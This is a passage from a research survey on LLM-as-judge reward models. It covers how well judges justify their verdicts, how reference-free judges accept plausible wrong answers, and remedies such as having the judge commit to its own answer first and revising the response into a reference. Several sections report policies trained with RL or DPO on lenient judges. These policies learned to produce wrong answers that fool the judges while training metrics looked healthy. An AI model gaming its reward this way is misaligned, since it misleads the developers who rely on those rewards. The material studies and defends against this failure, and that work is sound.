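| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
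| 8B, outcome-only | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| 8B, R-Align | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |
| 14B, before training | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| 14B, R-Align | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

Outcome-only training made the 14B judge's reasons clearly worse on all three tests, while its verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. This agrees with the drop in criterion accuracy found for STEP-GRM, but the 8B judge's reasons barely changed.

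The reference explanations are a weak point. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro combined the comments of several human reviewers. For the other two tests, it wrote the explanations itself after seeing the label, so the standard for sound reasoning was partly a justification of a verdict it already knew. Gemini-3-Pro also does unusually well by this standard, giving wrong reasons for only 1.6% of its right verdicts on PPE Preference. The HelpSteer3 figures are therefore the most credible.

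They also offer weak evidence that writing a rubric helps. One of RM-R1's 32B judges classifies the task and then writes a rubric or a solution, and it gave wrong reasons for 32.9% of its correct verdicts. The 32B version whose prompt asks only for an evaluation gave wrong reasons for 50.7%. The two started from different models, so the prompt may not be the cause of the difference.

Better reasons seem to matter for the policy. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each judge and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks:

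| Size of judge | Untrained judge | Outcome-only judge | R-Align judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Training the judge only on outcomes generally raised its accuracy but made almost no difference to the policy. Rewarding the judge's reasons as well added about two points.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar result using human reasons. They had GPT-5 split the comments of HelpSteer3's annotators into short checklists of reasons, then measured how much of each checklist a judge recovered. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so that a vague remark would not count several times. The best of 19 recent models recovered only about 40%.

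They then trained a judge with a reward that multiplies the outcome reward by a score for the judge's list of reasons, so a wrong verdict gets no reward. The score is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose the annotator gave four reasons and the judge matches two of them. If those are the first two on the judge's list, the score is $(1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$. If they are the first and fourth, it is $(1 + 2/4)/4 = 0.375$. This training raised the judge's match with human reasons from 25% to 37%, and its accuracy on JudgeBench was 7 points higher than with outcome-only training.

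In both methods, the explanation or checklist affects the reward but is not in the judge's prompt, so the judge has to generate the reasons itself. Training this way keeps much of the information in a rubric and avoids the main risk of a reference answer.

A mismatch with human reasons doesn't prove that the verdict came first, because the judge may have found a good reason that the annotator left out. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same choice. Rubric-ARM and CE-RM-4B write the rubric before the responses are shown, so the rubric can't be written to favour one of them. The judge can still interpret the criteria to favour one response when it applies them. Reversing a decisive criterion could test for this, for example by requiring the answer about thumb wars to discuss only armed conflict. The verdict should then change if the judge follows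 its rubric, but not if it had already picked a winner.

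## How judges behave when no reference exists

Without a reference answer, a judge can rely only on the response and its own knowledge. Its typical mistake is to accept an answer that looks right but is wrong. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The response correctly works out 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. A 7B judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

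### How often judges accept wrong answers

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested prompted judges in three languages. They first checked each judge's knowledge of the task it was assessing, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the correct/incorrect verdicts in some settings, though usually fewer. The changes generally agreed with a subset of human labels, so most of them were probably corrections.

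*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that every model it tested as a judge was good at recognising correct answers but poor at identifying incorrect ones. Such a judge can look accurate when most of the answers are right and fail badly when most are wrong. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells were right. Without the answer key, open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

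### Training a policy on a reference-free judge

Lenient verdicts do more damage when used as rewards, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without a reference, and was trained by DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. A program compared the final answers with the known ones only to measure the results. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room for reasoning.

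| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts (one run) | 65.1% | 90.6% |

By the end of training, more than three-quarters of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. The judge's rewards seem to be the cause, because the same training with rewards based on the known answers raised accuracy by about 3 points and barely changed the judge's leniency.

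Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted the new mistakes. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards. For Qwen3-14B, the figure rose from 57% to 77%. Requiring judges from three model families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou used that agreement as the reward, accuracy did not improve, and a fourth judge became easier to fool as well. Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so their mistakes overlap.

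How far a judge can overstate a policy's accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. The judge's pass rate exceeds the policy's accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - a(1-t) \;\leq\; 1-a$$

The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the correct ones it rejects. The gap can reach 80 points if the policy is right 20% of the time, but at most 10 if it is right 90% of the time. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, its starting accuracy was 83.6%, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the policy started at 89.3% and the judge slightly understated its accuracy. The risk is therefore greatest on problems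 the policy usually gets wrong, where it also has the most to learn.

This outcome does not always occur, even when accuracy is low. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the judge's pass rate rose in only three of five runs.

Wang found the same pattern with GRPO and separate, fixed judges. The two policies were small Qwen2.5 models, again working on GSM8K. The table shows results in per cent on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps. The last row is a control that used the known answers as the reward.

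| Source of the reward | 0.5B policy, accepted | 0.5B policy, correct | 1.5B policy, accepted | 1.5B policy, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 → 91 | 33 → 11 | 65 → 93 | 61 → 44 |
| Known answers | – | 33 → 32 | – | 61 → 65 |

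Weak judges made the policies worse, and the strongest judge did not improve them. On a larger set of 500 problems, rewards based on known answers raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so this policy could have improved with a better reward. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is only weak evidence against that judge. Its fall to 9% under the smallest judge is strong evidence against the smallest judge.

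Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely. Late in training, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, an 8B Llama judge accepted 76%, and a 7B OLMo-2 judge accepted 89%.

A developer watching the training could easily miss the problem. The answers the policies sampled during training at first became more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. In the four that Wang checked, this was mostly because the policy was sampling its most likely answer more often. The most likely answer was hardly more accurate than before.

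Both studies used judges that did little or no reasoning. Wang's judges immediately answered "Yes" or "No", and Zhou's had at most 256 tokens for a score and an explanation. A judge that works through each problem before grading should be harder to exploit on mathematics like this, and Zhou's remedy in effect makes the judge do that.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou had the same judge, Qwen3-4B, assess the trained policy's answers in four ways. The first three false acceptance rates come from 128 test problems and the fourth from the full set of 1,319.

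| What the judge does | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Scores the candidate answer | 0.89 |
| Scores it, with an instruction to solve the problem first and reject if unsure | 0.719 |
| Writes down its own answer, then compares the candidate with it | 0.012 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the candidate | 0.010 |

Telling the judge to solve the problem helped only a little. Requiring it to write down its own answer before making any comparison removed almost all the false acceptances, and that answer was right 97% of the time. A Llama-3.1-8B judge improved in the same way, with a false acceptance rate of 0.035 when it wrote its answer first.

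Zhou concludes that the judge had been anchoring on the candidate. The second and third rows use the same model and candidate, and both prompts ask for a solution, but the rows differ in whether the judge had settled on an answer before it used the candidate. Neither a lack of ability nor merely seeing the candidate can explain the difference in results, since the model was the same and hiding the candidate brought almost no further improvement.

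A bound supports this reading. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, and the judge accepts only matching answers, it can accept a wrong candidate only by reaching the same wrong answer. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when working alone, so its false acceptance rate should be at most 0.07. Its actual rate of 0.719 is about ten times that, so the candidate must have influenced the judge's solution or its verdict.

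The two judges also differed in other ways, though. The committing judge could accept only an answer that matched its own, while the other judge gave a score between 0 and 1 and accepted anything from 0.5 upwards. The ordinary output format also put the score before the explanation, so the judge may often have scored the candidate without writing out a solution. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the stricter rule or from writing out a solution. The remedy is equally useful either way, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the original error was due to anchoring. RM-R1's prompt also tells the judge to solve reasoning tasks first, but no rule makes its verdict agree with its solution.

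Zhou then used as the training reward the version of the check that hides the candidate answer until the judge has solved the problem. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false acceptance rate on the same problems rose from 0.65 to 0.89. With Gemma-3-12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the solver, the false acceptance rate stayed near 0.005 in all three runs.

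The check stopped the policies from earning rewards for wrong answers, but their accuracy stayed roughly flat. This may be due to the set-up rather than the check, since the training was short and even training with the known answers had added only about 3 points. Zhou did not train a policy on the version that leaves the candidate visible. That version might be less secure, because a policy could learn during training to write answers that influence the judge's own answer.

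Zhou also tested the remedy on programming, without training a policy. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, the judge selected one, and hidden tests checked whether it worked. When an 8B judge scored the programs directly, the share of selected programs it accepted was 37.8 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When the judge first committed to its own approach, the gap fell to 22.7 points. That is still far from the near-perfect result on GSM8K, perhaps because two correct programs can look quite different, so the judge cannot simply match answers. Ministral-3-8B also accepted too many of its own wrong answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but Zhou does not report results for the remedy there.

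### Problems the judge cannot solve

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works because that answer is usually right. A judge that usually gets the problem wrong can accept a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones, for the same reason that it can do worse than guessing when it chooses between two responses. Training would then push the policy towards the judge's mistakes. If such a judge's wrong answers rarely match the policy's, the judge accepts few wrong answers but also rejects nearly every correct one, so the policy has little to learn from.

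In Zhou's programming results, the remedy's effect depends on the judge's ability. Committing to its own solution first made the 1.7B judge worse, raising its gap from 58.8 to 63.7 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. Making it write a complete program instead of a sketch raised the gap to 66.4. The 14B judge, which committed first, had a gap of 22.5 points and did about as well as the 8B judge.

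A stronger judge can assess harder questions, but Krumdick and colleagues' results for GPT-4o suggest that it will still have trouble with those it can't answer. More reasoning won't help much if the judge lacks a fact it needs, but supplying the fact can. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports a test of a prompted judge on 500 pairs from HaluEval, a collection of true and invented answers. With only the question and the answer, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645. Background information raised this to 0.852, and a reference answer raised it to 0.919. Part of the reference's extra advantage arises simply because the correct answers repeat it. So where nobody has written a reference, source documents may provide much of the same benefit. For code, running tests can do so without requiring the judge to solve the problem.

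Before developers use a judge's rewards, they need to know which tasks it can't grade reliably. Kranti and Vajjala recommend comparing its verdicts with and without references on a sample of the task, which requires far fewer reference answers than training would. But this comparison won't reveal how the judge will treat a policy that has learned to exploit it, as the rise in false acceptance during Zhou's training shows.

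Open-ended tasks have no final answer to match. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work. CE-RM-4B already writes its criteria before it sees any response, but Hu and colleagues did not measure whether this makes it less likely to accept poor responses that look plausible.

### Turning the response into a reference

A judge can also write its own reference for an open-ended task, but a good response may look nothing like it. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this mismatch by revising the response to create the reference. A model corrects and improves the response, following the instruction and the criteria for the task. The judge then assesses the original against the improved version. For a pair of responses, the method picks one at random to revise and shows the reviser the other as guidance, with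 a warning that it may not be perfect.

On Tim's problem, a good revision of the response that answers 42 would price the bundle at $16 instead of $8 and correct the saving to $34. The rest would resemble the original, so comparing the two would show the judge exactly where the original went wrong.

The table compares ways of prompting GPT-4 to judge responses, showing how often each picks the preferred response, as a percentage. MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm contain human preferences on general requests. In many LLMBar pairs, the worse response looks better on the surface.

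| Reference given to GPT-4 | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 |
| None, majority of three verdicts | 81.2 | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Its own answer to the request | 81.5 | 67.7 | 79.9 |
| Its revision of a response | 83.0 | 72.9 | 79.0 |

Using a revised response as the reference worked better than using no reference on all three tests. The extra computation doesn't seem to be the reason, because a vote over three verdicts helped less. GPT-4's own answer lowered agreement on AlpacaFarm, where the tasks are more open-ended, but it was the best reference on LLMBar. Zhang and colleagues suggest it did well there because LLMBar's instructions often have a single right response.

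Revision avoids a problem that is clearest in story endings, where a human-written reference lowered GPT-4's agreement with human scores. The Kendall correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.238 without a reference, 0.176 with a human-written ending as the reference, and 0.251 with a revised ending. In translation, where human references already resemble the responses, revision had no advantage over them.

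A revised reference contains the reviser's mistakes. If the reviser also overlooks the word "each" in Tim's problem, it will leave the answer at 42, and the response will match its reference. Unlike committing first, RevisEval starts from the response, which makes this oversight more likely because the reviser has to notice the mistake while reading a plausible solution.

The results on JudgeBench, where the worse response in each pair contains an objective error, are mostly reassuring. Revision raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 64.0%, with large gains on knowledge and reasoning. But GPT-4o fell from 35.7% to 33.3% on coding, and GPT-4 Turbo fell from 69.6% to 64.3% on mathematics, though each decline is only a few pairs. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the reviser left an error in place, which would show how serious the problem is.

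Reference answers from a stronger model don't always help. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, on requests with precise formatting or wording instructions, Kev-4B scored 28% with GPT-5.6's references and 50% with a checklist. Choosing at random among the four responses would score 25%.

### Judges trained with and without references

Zhou, Wang, and Kranti and Vajjala all prompted general-purpose models to act as judges. There is much less evidence about whether training a judge with references changes its behaviour on tasks that have none.

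Training a model to judge does not guarantee that it will be strict. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time. Three of the judges, including a version of Prometheus-2, had been specially trained for the role. Without references, ratings clustered near the top of the scale and often changed when the same judge rated the same response again. The paper's explanation is that most responses look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

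Zhang and colleagues come closest to making the comparison needed here. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as a judge on 9,800 preference cases, once with evaluations GPT-4 wrote without references and once with evaluations it wrote with them. They kept only cases in which GPT-4 agreed with the human preference both with and without a reference. The test tasks had no references, so the judges trained with references used model-written ones.

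| Training | Reference in the test | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | None | 67.4 | 61.1 | 51.1 |
| With references | Llama's answer | 74.9 | 61.5 | 58.9 |
| With references | Llama's revision | 75.2 | 64.7 | 57.8 |
| With references | GPT-4's answer | 78.0 | 65.5 | 63.0 |
| With references | GPT-4's revision | 79.3 | 67.1 | 64.9 |

A judge trained to use references can be the better choice even for tasks that have none, provided a model writes one each time. Even an 8B model's references helped, and GPT-4's helped more. But the judge trained without references was a weak baseline. On AlpacaFarm, it changed 61% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places, so it often chose by position. A judge trained by reinforcement learning to reason for itself would have been a stronger one.

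The advantage also disappeared on stories. In a separate set of judges trained to score single texts, the judge trained without references had a correlation of 0.257 with human scores for story endings. With human-written references, the reference-trained judge's correlation was only 0.088, but it was 0.260 with revised ones.

Each of these judges was tested with the same kind of prompt it was trained on, so the results compare two complete systems and don't show how a reference-trained judge performs without a reference. JudgeLM measured this in a crossed test and found a difference of only 0.18 points, but the judges in that test were supervised and gave their scores before explaining them. Both that test and the table above measure which of two responses the judge prefers. A judge can always prefer the better response and still score both too highly, so neither result shows whether training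 with references makes a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer when it judges that answer alone.
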